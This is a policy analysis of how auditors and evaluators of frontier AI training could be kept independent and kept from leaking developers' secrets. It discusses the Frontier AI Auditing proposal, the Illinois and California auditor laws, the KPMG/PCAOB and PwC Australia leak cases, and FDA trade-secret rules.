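A professor with a permanent post depends less on a developer's goodwill than most evaluators do, because the university pays the salary and the job is still there when the evaluation ends. That security would also make a cooling-off period less of a burden for academics than for a METR researcher or a civil servant. Academics also work under their own names, so a leak, or a report that proved far too lenient, could damage a reputation that took decades to build.

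Academic experts are less independent when their research depends on industry. A developer may fund a professor's laboratory or provide free computing power through an agreement with the university, so the professor has no contract to report. The panel's declaration form covers support for the institution, so it includes these arrangements. The list of ties the Commission must consider for evaluators does not mention grants, although evaluators' declarations of interests should reveal important ones. Uuk warns that regulators and safety researchers lose independence when they rely on the same few companies for data, computing power and expertise. Even without personal gain, a professor has a reason to be lenient if doctoral students would otherwise lose their computing credits.

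Some academics also work part-time for AI companies. The panel's rules prohibit this during a member's term, and an evaluator must stay independent throughout the appointment. But the evaluation regulation would not stop a professor from taking a part-time post with a rival of the evaluated company as soon as the evaluation ended. The professor might not think of this as changing jobs, since the university would remain the main employer. Any cooling-off period for academics should therefore cover consultancies and part-time posts as well as full-time jobs.

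Secrecy also conflicts with how academics build a career. Uuk asked the Commission to publish redacted summaries of its evaluations, but the final regulation does not require this, so an academic could spend months on work that nobody outside the Commission ever sees. That will put off some good candidates, particularly those without a permanent post. An evaluator might also later use an idea from a developer's reward function in their own research, perhaps without remembering where it came from. A published paper would reveal the idea to all of the developer's competitors, not just the one that hires a departing engineer. The AI Office could offer to check evaluators' manuscripts for confidential material, though it would need to do so quickly and without letting the developer block publication.

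Professors often rely on students for detailed work, and AI companies are natural employers for those students afterwards. Panel members cannot delegate their responsibilities, but the rules for evaluators contain no such ban. One professor could hardly inspect a large training run alone. If the professor brought in a research group, several people would learn the developer's methods shortly before looking for their first job in industry.

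Security is easier to fix. University networks have to serve students, visitors and outside collaborators, which makes them a poor place to keep a training recipe. One criterion in the European Commission's regulation is whether an expert has adequate security protocols "or has access to" them, so an academic could use somebody else's. The Commission could require academics to read sensitive files only in a secure room, on a computer it provides. Students who had not been appointed as experts would then have no access, and the files would not need to pass through the university's systems.

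Academics would therefore be most useful as specialists within a team of professional inspectors. The professionals could search the logs and account for the computing power, then ask a professor a narrow question, such as whether a forty-step coding environment is likely to teach a model general habits of acting. The professor could answer it from the environment's code, its reward function and a sample of sessions, without learning the data mixture or the order of the training stages.

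## Accredited audit firms: a detailed proposal and the first state laws

The European Commission can choose its own experts to examine a model. A government could instead leave inspections to private firms and have a separate body accredit them. That body could withdraw accreditation from a firm that leaks secrets or goes easy on a client. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, describes such a system in detail. Some of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the practical obstacles but could also gain business from the system. Later that year, Illinois passed a law requiring large developers to hire an auditor, and California passed one that regulates the auditors but gives developers' secrets very little protection.

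### How deep an audit would go

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor learns about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own statements |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Samples of logs and data, and records of computing use |
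| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The training data, detailed logs and verified computing records |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident records and several independent teams |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Neither would be enough to enforce a ban on training agents, because even an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. AAL-3 should reveal major hidden training runs, but the paper described it as very difficult at the time and said it might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Enforcing a ban on agents would therefore require the kind of audit that exposes nearly the whole training recipe for years at a time.

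The Boeing 737 MAX, discussed in the paper's appendix on other industries, shows the danger of letting a company inspect itself, even though that would best protect its recipe. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees, who had the access and expertise to check the work, were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

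### Reading the recipe on site

Under the proposal, a company could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at its own offices and under a restrictive NDA. Suppose five auditors are checking the no-agents rule. Two could read the environments and reward functions in a monitored room while the other three account for the computing power and test the models. The first two would then tell the others whether any environment trains a model to act over many steps, without describing how its rewards work.

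The paper borrows this idea from mergers, where companies often give confidential files to a "clean team" whose members are kept out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. This is a good precedent because merging companies may be competitors and the deal may fall through. But a clean team protects secrets only while its members stay out of those decisions, and an auditor who joins a rival's research staff no longer stays out of them.

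*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests dividing sensitive information among auditors who have passed rigorous background checks. METR already limits access in a similar way, but the proposal makes a lead auditor responsible for combining the evidence and for the whole audit's conclusions. A lead auditor with access to all the sensitive information could leak it, but if they see only their colleagues' conclusions, they have to vouch for work they cannot check. A sensible compromise would be to let the lead auditor read selected files on site when two colleagues' findings conflict.

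The access agreement would specify how auditors may use and store information, and what happens if they misuse it. Auditors who broke it could face contractual liability, professional sanctions and, where appropriate, legal penalties. An independent mediator would help settle disputes over access, and an auditor could draw a negative conclusion if the company refused access without good reason. Without that last rule, a developer could withhold any embarrassing reward function by calling it a trade secret and still pass a training inspection.

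### Shares, contracts and waiting periods

Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, but other team members could if they disclosed them. The paper allows this because many experts hold such shares, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. The rule mainly guards against lenient audits. An auditor who owns shares in a rival is a greater threat to secrecy. They would profit if the rival used the company's training recipe, so the ban should cover those shares too.

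AI companies usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Standard terms could also make secrecy easier to enforce, because a rival hiring a former auditor would already know what that person had promised about information they remember and jobs they take later.

The paper's summary calls for cooling-off periods, which would make a developer's former employees wait before becoming auditors and former auditors wait before joining a developer. The first wait reduces bias and also helps protect confidential information, since someone who left OpenAI last month could reveal its methods while auditing Anthropic.

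The paper's fuller discussion is narrower than its summary. It mentions only moves between auditing organisations and "audited companies", and it does not propose how long the restriction should last. If a law used that wording, an auditor who had studied Anthropic's training could perhaps join OpenAI the next day, provided the auditor's firm did not also audit OpenAI. Legislators who want to protect training recipes should use the summary's wording and name the rival companies it covers.

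### Accreditation and the body that audits the auditors

The basic level of accreditation would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Firms could be accredited based on their qualified staff and quality controls, while people without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Accrediting individuals as well as firms would help protect secrets, because if a firm quietly dismissed a careless auditor, the next firm could look up why that person had lost their credential.

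*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body to set standards and discipline auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US. A government would give final approval to the body's standards. The body could fine auditors, withdraw accreditation or refer serious cases for enforcement. It could also pay more than a government agency to attract experts. To keep it independent, its board would include many people from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

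A second auditor could check an audit by repeating it with equivalent access. An oversight body would also receive unredacted reports at AAL-3. Both measures would make lenient audits harder to hide, but they would let more people see the developer's training recipe. If the body kept the reports, it would hold secrets from every developer audited at that level, and former PCAOB staff have leaked confidential inspection plans to a firm the board inspects. The body's inspectors could reduce that risk by reading the reports at the audit firm's offices and taking away only their findings about the auditor.

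### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The Act takes effect in January 2027 and its annual audit requirement a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act applies to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois largely modelled the Act on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

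The audit covers compliance, so it may not go very deep into training. Developers must publish a framework on matters such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). How much confidential material the auditor needs to see will depend largely on what the developer promises in its framework. Minutes and emails may be enough to check a promise that a committee approves each new model, but checking a promise never to reward a model for deceiving its overseers would require someone to read the reward functions.

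Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first figure is about what an AAL-2 audit might cost. A developer that valued its recipe at hundreds of millions of dollars might risk the penalty rather than show the recipe to an auditor it distrusted. It can probably avoid that choice, because the Act has the developer hire its own auditor. This lets it look for a firm with good security, but also for a lenient one.

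### California registers auditors and drops their secrecy duty

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The companion law, CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary status for auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by January 2028, but developers are not required to hire one.

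An earlier version of AB 1405, preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), protected developers with a duty of confidentiality and a limit on later employment, both of which are missing from the final law.

| | AB 1405, earlier version | AB 1405 as enacted | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Auditors that enrol with the state | Auditors that register, using teams with the necessary skills | IVO status is open to auditors the agency judges to have the expertise |
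| Disqualifying ties | A financial interest in the client, or a job there in the past 12 months | Interests likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, or a job in the past 12 months on the matter under audit | The agency considers dependence on the client and conflicts of interest; fees may not depend on results |
| Secrecy duty | No disclosure without the client's written consent, with exceptions | None | None |
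| Penalty for a leak | None stated | None specific to leaks; breaking the law can lead to removal from the registry | The agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when setting rules for suspension |
| Later employment | No job with the client for 12 months | No job talks with the client during the audit | No rule |

The dropped secrecy duty had weaknesses. Like the US Trade Secrets Act, it barred disclosing confidential information but not using it. It also would have let an auditor share that information, for professional consultation, with another enrolled auditor who might be working for a rival. Even so, the duty would have applied by law to every enrolled auditor. Under the final text, developers must rely on their contracts and on general trade-secret law. The law does allow auditors to redact their own trade secrets from the procedures they file with the state.

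In April 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) proposed amendments to tighten restrictions on moves between auditors and their clients. By September 2026, the bill no longer included the 12-month ban on such moves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* lists industry associations, including TechCA, among the bill's opponents. The ban would have made auditors less lenient, but neither version would have prevented an auditor from joining a client's rival.

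The final law may increase the risk of a leak by requiring auditors to keep any documents needed to show the basis of their results for at least ten years. If an auditor read a reward function on site and concluded that a coding tool was not an agent, the reward function would be the strongest evidence, but keeping a copy would defeat much of the purpose of reading it on site. EU authorities, by contrast, must delete the data they collect under the AI Act once they no longer need it. California could let auditors meet the requirement by keeping an encrypted copy that neither they nor the developer could open alone.

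Registration is a much weaker check than accreditation. An auditor gives the agency its contact details, certifications, a short description of its services and its operating procedures. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence, and the registry must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement. IVO status is closer to accreditation, since the agency has to judge an applicant's expertise and independence and can withdraw the designation.

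Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accounting firms therefore have an established disciplinary system, which specialist AI evaluators lack.

The agency can still fix some of the gaps, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further standards of professional conduct. It could write a secrecy duty that covers the use of confidential information as well as its disclosure, and make a breach grounds for removal. It has until registration becomes compulsory in 2029, but auditors will start work under the Illinois law a year earlier, before California's registry has to exist.

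### Fees from the audited company

California allows developers to pay their auditors. SB 813 permits reasonable market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result, and AB 1405 similarly allows reasonable compensation. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts such fees at lower assurance levels but warns that a fixed fee is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. The paper notes that Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both fees if its audit had been harsh.

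The paper proposes separating auditing from consulting, limiting how much of a firm's income comes from one client, and finding other sources of payment, with progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. The authors doubt that AI auditors could stay below these limits. A firm whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would receive 20% of its income from each.

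The firm could dilute that share by taking on other business, as Accenture has, but it would then have more clients who might want what it knows. Pooled or public funding would avoid this problem. Client fees do help protect secrecy, since a firm that leaks one developer's training recipe can expect to lose the others' business. The fees are mainly a problem for the public, which needs an auditor willing to report bad news.

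### Too few auditors, and too many rivals per auditor

Few organisations have people who can read reinforcement-learning code, trace computing power and judge a company's internal controls, all of which an audit of training needs. The proposal would let large professional firms hire specialists as subcontractors or form consortia with them. It would also train academics, including graduate students, and automate parts of the work. These measures could expand auditing capacity fairly quickly, but each subcontractor is another organisation whose staff and computers a developer has to trust. The lead firm would need to pass its secrecy duties on to every subcontractor, and the developer should be able to enforce those duties directly.

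The shortage also weakens the threat of losing accreditation. If only three firms could audit frontier training, withdrawing accreditation from one might leave several developers without an auditor, and the other two firms might not have enough staff to take them on. Both the firms and the oversight body would know this, so fines and bans on individual auditors would be more credible penalties until there were more firms.

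With so few firms, one may end up learning several rivals' training recipes. The paper's main remedies are clean-team information barriers and compartmentalized audits, but these require more staff. If a firm had four specialists in reward functions and assigned two to OpenAI and two to Anthropic, it would have nobody left for Google unless it used someone who had already seen a rival's recipe. A developer could ask for a rule that nobody who has read its recipe may read a rival's for a year, though firms would then have to turn away some work.

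There is a good argument for letting a firm audit several developers, because an auditor who has seen only one company may mistake its habits for normal practice. An auditor who has seen how four companies build coding environments will recognise an unusual one at the fifth. The firm could keep much of this benefit by sharing general criteria between its teams, such as a rule for when a coding tool counts as an agent, while keeping each client's examples separate.

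### Safe harbours and insurance for a leak

An audit firm earns perhaps $1 million from an AAL-2 audit, but its client could lose far more if the recipe leaked. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that fear of lawsuits could drive auditors away from the riskiest systems. Its main example is a company that sues its auditor over an honest but damaging report after its share price falls. The paper proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. Auditors would have to show that they met its conditions, which include not removing or misusing sensitive information.

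An auditor who sold a recipe would clearly lose this protection, but the paper's conditions do not settle who should bear the loss when an auditor followed every security rule and was hacked anyway. Small firms may refuse the work if auditors are liable, while a developer that has to bear the loss has more reason to resist audits, especially compulsory ones. California's two laws contain no safe harbour for auditors, so auditors and developers will have to settle the question in their contracts.

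Professional liability insurance could cover part of the gap. It generally pays, up to a fixed limit, when a professional's mistake causes a client a loss. The price would depend on how likely a leak is. Suppose again that a leaked recipe would cost a developer $100 million. If one audit in a thousand caused such a leak, the expected loss would be $100,000 per audit, a tenth of a $1 million fee. If one in a hundred did, the expected loss would equal the whole fee, before the insurer added its costs and profit. Insurers have almost no record of such leaks from which to estimate the risk, so they would probably offer low limits or charge high premiums.

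Insurance would work best for an identifiable accident, such as a stolen laptop or a misfiled training log. It would help much less if an auditor deliberately sold a secret, because these policies usually exclude dishonest acts. It would hardly help with misuse of residual knowledge, which is very hard to prove. Insurers could also reduce the risk by requiring monitored devices and security tests before selling a policy.

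A workable contract might require the audit firm to carry a set amount of insurance and cap its liability for accidents at that amount. The cap would not apply to anyone who leaked deliberately. The developer would bear the rest of an accidental loss, which is reasonable if it chose the auditor and decided where the auditor could read the files. If the state chose the auditor and compelled access, the state should bear more of the loss.

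## Financial audit: leaked inspection lists at KPMG and leaked tax plans at PwC Australia

Listed companies in the US already have the kind of audit system that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for AI developers. When a company publishes its accounts, a private accounting firm checks a sample of the records behind them, documents its work in files called workpapers, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The company pays the firm, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that inspects these audits under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each year the PCAOB examines a selection of the largest firms' audits. It tells a firm which audits it has chosen only shortly beforehand, because a firm with more notice could improve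 the files.

Unlike a training recipe, the PCAOB's list of audits to inspect is the inspectors' own secret, and the firm under inspection wants it. An AI inspectorate would have similar secrets, such as which training runs it planned to examine.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG responded partly by recruiting Brian Sweet, an associate director on the PCAOB team that inspected it. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an SEC order whose facts KPMG admitted, reports that Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015 and brought them to KPMG. The files included the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the areas inspectors would focus on, and the criteria for choosing audits.

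Sweet started at KPMG on 4 May. Over lunch that day, David Middendorf, a senior partner responsible for audit quality, asked him whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank, and Sweet indicated that it would. Sweet later testified that Middendorf told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Within a week or two, Sweet had given his bosses the complete inspection list.

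Prosecutors alleged that another boss, Thomas Whittle, told Sweet he was at his most valuable to KPMG right then and would soon be less so (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *5 Former KPMG Executives And PCAOB Employees Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, 2018). If Whittle did say this, his remark supports a cooling-off period, because a new employer has most reason to press a former inspector for secrets in the first few weeks.

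KPMG got the 2015 list too late to change much, because it had already locked the workpapers for all but two of the audits. Instead, Sweet told some audit partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers. KPMG had also hired a consultant to predict the 2016 selections, and Sweet gave the consultant the PCAOB's selection criteria. A model built on those criteria could have stayed useful for longer than a list, which goes out of date within a year.

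In April 2016 Sweet also helped a colleague pitch for a Spanish bank's audit by sending PCAOB comments on how another Spanish bank's auditor had fallen short. This was a small part of the case, but it is the closest to what AI developers fear, because a former inspector used confidential information about one firm's failings to help a competitor win business.

#### The leaks from serving inspectors

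Sweet soon had a source inside the PCAOB. Cynthia Holder, a friend who led inspections there, wanted to join him at KPMG, and he was urging his bosses to hire her. On 12 May 2015 she sent him a confidential document he had asked for. The SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018) alleges that about two weeks later she told the PCAOB's ethics staff she had stopped working on KPMG matters to pursue a job at the firm, but that in June she still told Sweet the PCAOB had cancelled one of its KPMG inspections. She joined KPMG in August.

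Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, replaced her as a source. He was angry at missing a promotion. By then he was assigned to a different audit firm, but the SEC alleged that he could still open the KPMG list in an internal database. A notice warned users that misuse could bring civil or criminal penalties. On 28 March 2016 Wada phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients.

KPMG had issued its opinions on these audits, but this time the workpapers were still open because professional standards allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. Middendorf, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt, had staff review the files of seven banks on the list. To hide the purpose, Britt told colleagues that the review was routine work on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme. In some cases KPMG did audit work that it had not done during the audit itself, according to trial evidence summarised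 in *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

KPMG's inspection results improved sharply. The PCAOB had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' loan-loss allowances, the sums banks set aside for loans they expect to go unpaid. In 2016 inspectors had no comments on the general allowance, and they marked two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as examples of especially good work. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks that KPMG audited and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work at six. The contrast suggests that KPMG had improved its files much more than its auditing, although the banks were different and the numbers are small.

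In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for that year, along with his CV, because he wanted a job at KPMG too. In February he gave her what she understood to be the final list of 47 clients. "This is information that's too good not to use," Middendorf told Sweet. The audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more than the year before. But one partner suspected a leak when Sweet warned her that inspectors were coming, and her concerns reached the firm's management. KPMG reported the matter to the PCAOB and began an investigation.

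The leaks had lasted almost two years. They came to light because KPMG could not use the list without telling more people, and one of them was honest enough to report the leaks. Three inspectors allegedly broke the PCAOB's ethics rules, which already covered the leaks in full. Employees had to certify that they would not disclose confidential information or use it for private gain, and both duties continued after they left. These rules go further than the US Trade Secrets Act, which covers disclosure but not use.

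### The fine and the overturned convictions

In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and to have an independent consultant review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered widespread cheating by KPMG auditors in internal training exams, so the $50 million was not a penalty for the leak alone. KPMG also began locking its electronic workpapers within two business days instead of 45 days. That change may prove more useful than the fine, because it greatly shortens the time a firm has to use a leaked list to alter finished audits.

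Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial, and in March 2019 a jury convicted them of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

#### Whether an inspection list is property

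The wire fraud statute requires prosecutors to prove a scheme to obtain money or property. Before the trial, the defendants argued that the PCAOB's confidential information was not property. The judge disagreed, because the lists were "something of value" to the PCAOB, which had spent time and resources making them.

The Supreme Court undermined that reasoning in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), when it overturned the convictions of New Jersey officials who had closed access lanes to a bridge to punish a mayor. The court held that the officials had misused regulatory power, but that taking property was not the object of their scheme and the staff time they wasted was only incidental. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, then applied this ruling to a leak in *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022). An official had revealed planned changes in government health-care payments,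 and hedge funds used the information to trade shares. The court decided that the plans were not property. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Applies Supreme Court Decision* (2023) explains that the agency could still choose whether to adopt the changes after the leak, and that the disclosure had no direct effect on public funds.

In July 2023 prosecutors conceded that the same logic covered the KPMG case. In a *Motion Information Statement* filed with the Second Circuit, they accepted that they had not proved the lists were property, because the information had value only for regulating. The court granted the motion that December so that prosecutors could dismiss the charges, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Holder had already served eight months in prison when a judge threw out her convictions in March 2024. Sweet, Whittle and Britt also had their convictions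 vacated, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

So none of the six still has a conviction from the case. Because both sides agreed on the outcome, the appeals court never had to rule on inspection lists in a contested case. The professional penalties did not depend on whether the lists counted as property. In 2018 Sweet agreed to be barred from practising before the SEC as an accountant, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). By July 2021, all six no longer held their accounting licences, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021).

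For AI inspection, the ruling matters more for the inspectors' secrets than for the developer's. The Second Circuit accepted that confidential information can be property when a business makes money by gathering and distributing it. The comparison is imperfect because a developer sells the use of its models and not the training recipe, but the recipe clearly has commercial value to the developer. A schedule of which training runs to inspect has no commercial value to an inspectorate. A law that creates an AI inspectorate should therefore make leaking inspection plans a specific offence, so that prosecutors do not have to rely on fraud law.

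### PwC Australia and the Treasury's tax plans

From 2013 Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, advised the Australian Treasury as an outside expert on new rules to stop multinationals from avoiding tax. The Treasury needed people who knew how companies would react, much as an AI inspectorate needs people who know how developers train models. Collins signed confidentiality agreements but shared the government's plans with colleagues in Australia and abroad. PwC used the plans to approach multinationals, including American technology companies, with ways around a law that took effect in January 2016.

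Collins did not face personal sanctions until late 2022, when the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax advisers, ended his registration and barred him from reapplying for two years. In 2023 Australia's financial regulator banned him from providing financial services for eight years. The Treasury referred the matter to the federal police in May 2023.

The firm lost far more, mostly because it lost customers. In May 2023 the Australian Senate published internal emails showing that the information had reached dozens of PwC staff. The chief executive stepped down within days, and public bodies began refusing to give the firm new work. PwC then sold its government consulting business, which had brought in about a fifth of its revenue, for one Australian dollar. A Senate committee concluded in *PwC: A Calculated Breach of Trust* (2023) that the firm had deliberately tried to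 cover up the breach.

This somewhat supports using large firms to inspect AI training. A firm with a big government business has much more to lose than METR, which could not pay for a leaked recipe. But the threat of losing that business did not deter PwC, probably because the work from multinationals came quickly, while the punishment took more than seven years and fell partly on people who had played no role. An inspector at a large firm, including Accenture, also has more colleagues who can profit from a secret.

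The agreements also bound Collins more tightly than the colleagues who used his information to make sales. An AI inspectorate that hires a partner from a professional firm should make the firm sign the agreement too, make it liable if anyone there uses the information, and require an information barrier between the partner and the sales staff.

### The one-year rule in Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the main US cooling-off rule for company auditors. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller, chief accounting officer or equivalent worked on its audit for that firm during the year before the current audit began. The rule does not stop the auditor from taking the job.

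The rule helps prevent leniency in two ways. An auditor who hopes to become a client's finance chief knows that moving too soon would make the firm lose that client. After the move, the rule also stops the auditor's former colleagues from immediately checking the accounts of someone they know and trust. But the rule doesn't protect against leaks. It applies when an auditor joins the client, which already owns the information in its accounts, and not when an auditor joins the client's closest competitor.

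Section 206 did not cover Sweet either, because he moved from the regulator to an audit firm. The Act separately requires the PCAOB to bar former staff from practising before it for up to a year. Like the US rules for former officials, this bar limits whom they may represent but still lets them work for a firm they inspected.

A one-year ban on joining an inspected firm would have made the list Sweet took almost worthless by the time he arrived. It would have done less to stop Holder and Wada, who leaked while they still worked for the PCAOB. A job they had to wait a year for would have tempted them less, but Wada's first leak seems to have been motivated more by resentment than by the prospect of a job.

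### Whether the revolving door makes overseers lenient

Regulators who expect to leave for the private sector do not always go easy on industry. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later left for private firms that defend such cases had been tougher than their colleagues, probably because law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win. In the SEC's Washington office, however, the study found some signs of leniency.

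Research on credit ratings suggests the opposite. Rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and their analysts sometimes take jobs at the companies they rate. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared such analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but the study found no inflation in their ratings of other companies.

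These findings are compatible because the lawyers and the credit analysts were trying to impress different kinds of employer. A defence law firm gains from hiring a lawyer known for being tough, whereas a company gains from a generous rating of its own debt. An AI inspector who hopes to work for the developer under inspection is in much the same position as the credit analysts. One who hopes to join an audit firm, or a rival developer's safety team, may have reason to be strict. A rule meant to prevent leniency should therefore focus on inspectors who move to the company they inspected.

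Audit research also gives some support to the worry behind section 206. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Menon and Williams studied US companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. These companies reported larger unexplained accounting adjustments than others and were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts. Both can be signs that managers have manipulated the figures. But companies with aggressive accounting may prefer to hire former auditors, so the study is weaker evidence of leniency than the ratings study, which compares judgements of the same company.

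None of these studies measures leakage, and an SEC lawyer who is tough on a defendant can still take its secrets to a new employer.

### Lessons for inspecting AI training

The most practical lesson from KPMG is to restrict access to inspection plans. Wada no longer worked on KPMG inspections, so the database should have blocked him from opening the list, not just displayed a warning. METR already tries to limit sensitive material to the people on a project. An AI inspectorate should do the same with its own plans and block copying to personal drives. It should also cut off an inspector's access to a developer's material as soon as the inspector starts looking for a job there, since Holder's declaration to the ethics office depended on her honesty.

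The inspectorate can also make a leaked plan less useful. It could choose which training runs to examine at the last moment, and choose again whenever an inspector leaves to join the developer being inspected. An equivalent of KPMG's shorter deadline for locking workpapers would be for the developer to give the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of its training logs every day. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the files, so the developer could not rewrite the logs undetected, even if it later learned which runs the inspectors had picked.

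Penalties should also apply to the company that receives a secret. Sweet's bosses asked him for the list, and PwC sold advice based on the Treasury's plans. A former inspector faces similar pressure at an AI developer, where one good idea about reward functions may be worth more than their salary. The law could require a developer that hires a former inspector to keep them off work related to what they saw, and could fine the developer heavily if its managers ask for a rival's methods.

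Other remedies from auditing do not transfer to AI training, because a training recipe is harder to replace than an inspection list. The PCAOB responded to the leak of its 2016 list by inspecting ten other banks. The Treasury's plans would have become public anyway when the government announced the law. A developer cannot switch to an equally good recipe after a leak, and nobody can predict when the leaked one will lose its value. For a recipe, preventing a leak therefore matters more than repairing the damage.

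Leaks of recipes would also be harder to detect. KPMG had to warn the partners on the list, and PwC had to contact clients, so both left a trail of messages and witnesses. A former inspector could use what they remember of a recipe without leaving such a trail. The audit cases mostly involve files, emails and lists read out over the phone, so they offer little evidence on how often people misuse what they merely remember.

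## Drug regulators: reviewers who see trade secrets and then join industry

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read trade secrets that resemble an AI training recipe much more closely than an inspection list or a tax plan does. To get approval to sell a new medicine in the US, a company has to tell the FDA how it makes the drug as well as how the drug performed in trials. *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists drug formulas, manufacturing processes and sterilization methods among the trade secrets in the agency's files. The FDA holds such files for competing companies, and some of its reviewers later go to work for those companies.

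Drug companies also have little choice about sharing trade secrets with the FDA. A company that distrusts its reviewers can only refuse by giving up the American market, whereas an AI developer could withdraw silently from METR's 2026 pilot. The FDA therefore has to keep secrets for firms that did not choose it, as an AI inspectorate with legal powers would.

### A ban on using secrets as well as revealing them

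The main law written for these files is a single clause, 21 U.S.C. 331(j). The official text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, forbids "any person" to reveal information about a method or process that qualifies for trade-secret protection outside the department and the courts, or to use it to their own advantage. The ban applies to information acquired under listed parts of the drug laws, including those on new-drug applications and factory inspections. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to three years if the offender meant to defraud or mislead.

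Section 331(j) fills two gaps in the Trade Secrets Act, which does not punish use and may not reach former officials. It covers use, and "any person" includes a former reviewer. Suppose a reviewer joins a rival company and improves its sterilization process with a method she read about at the FDA. She has used the method even if she told nobody where it came from, and a prosecutor could argue that her salary or bonus shows she used it to her own advantage.

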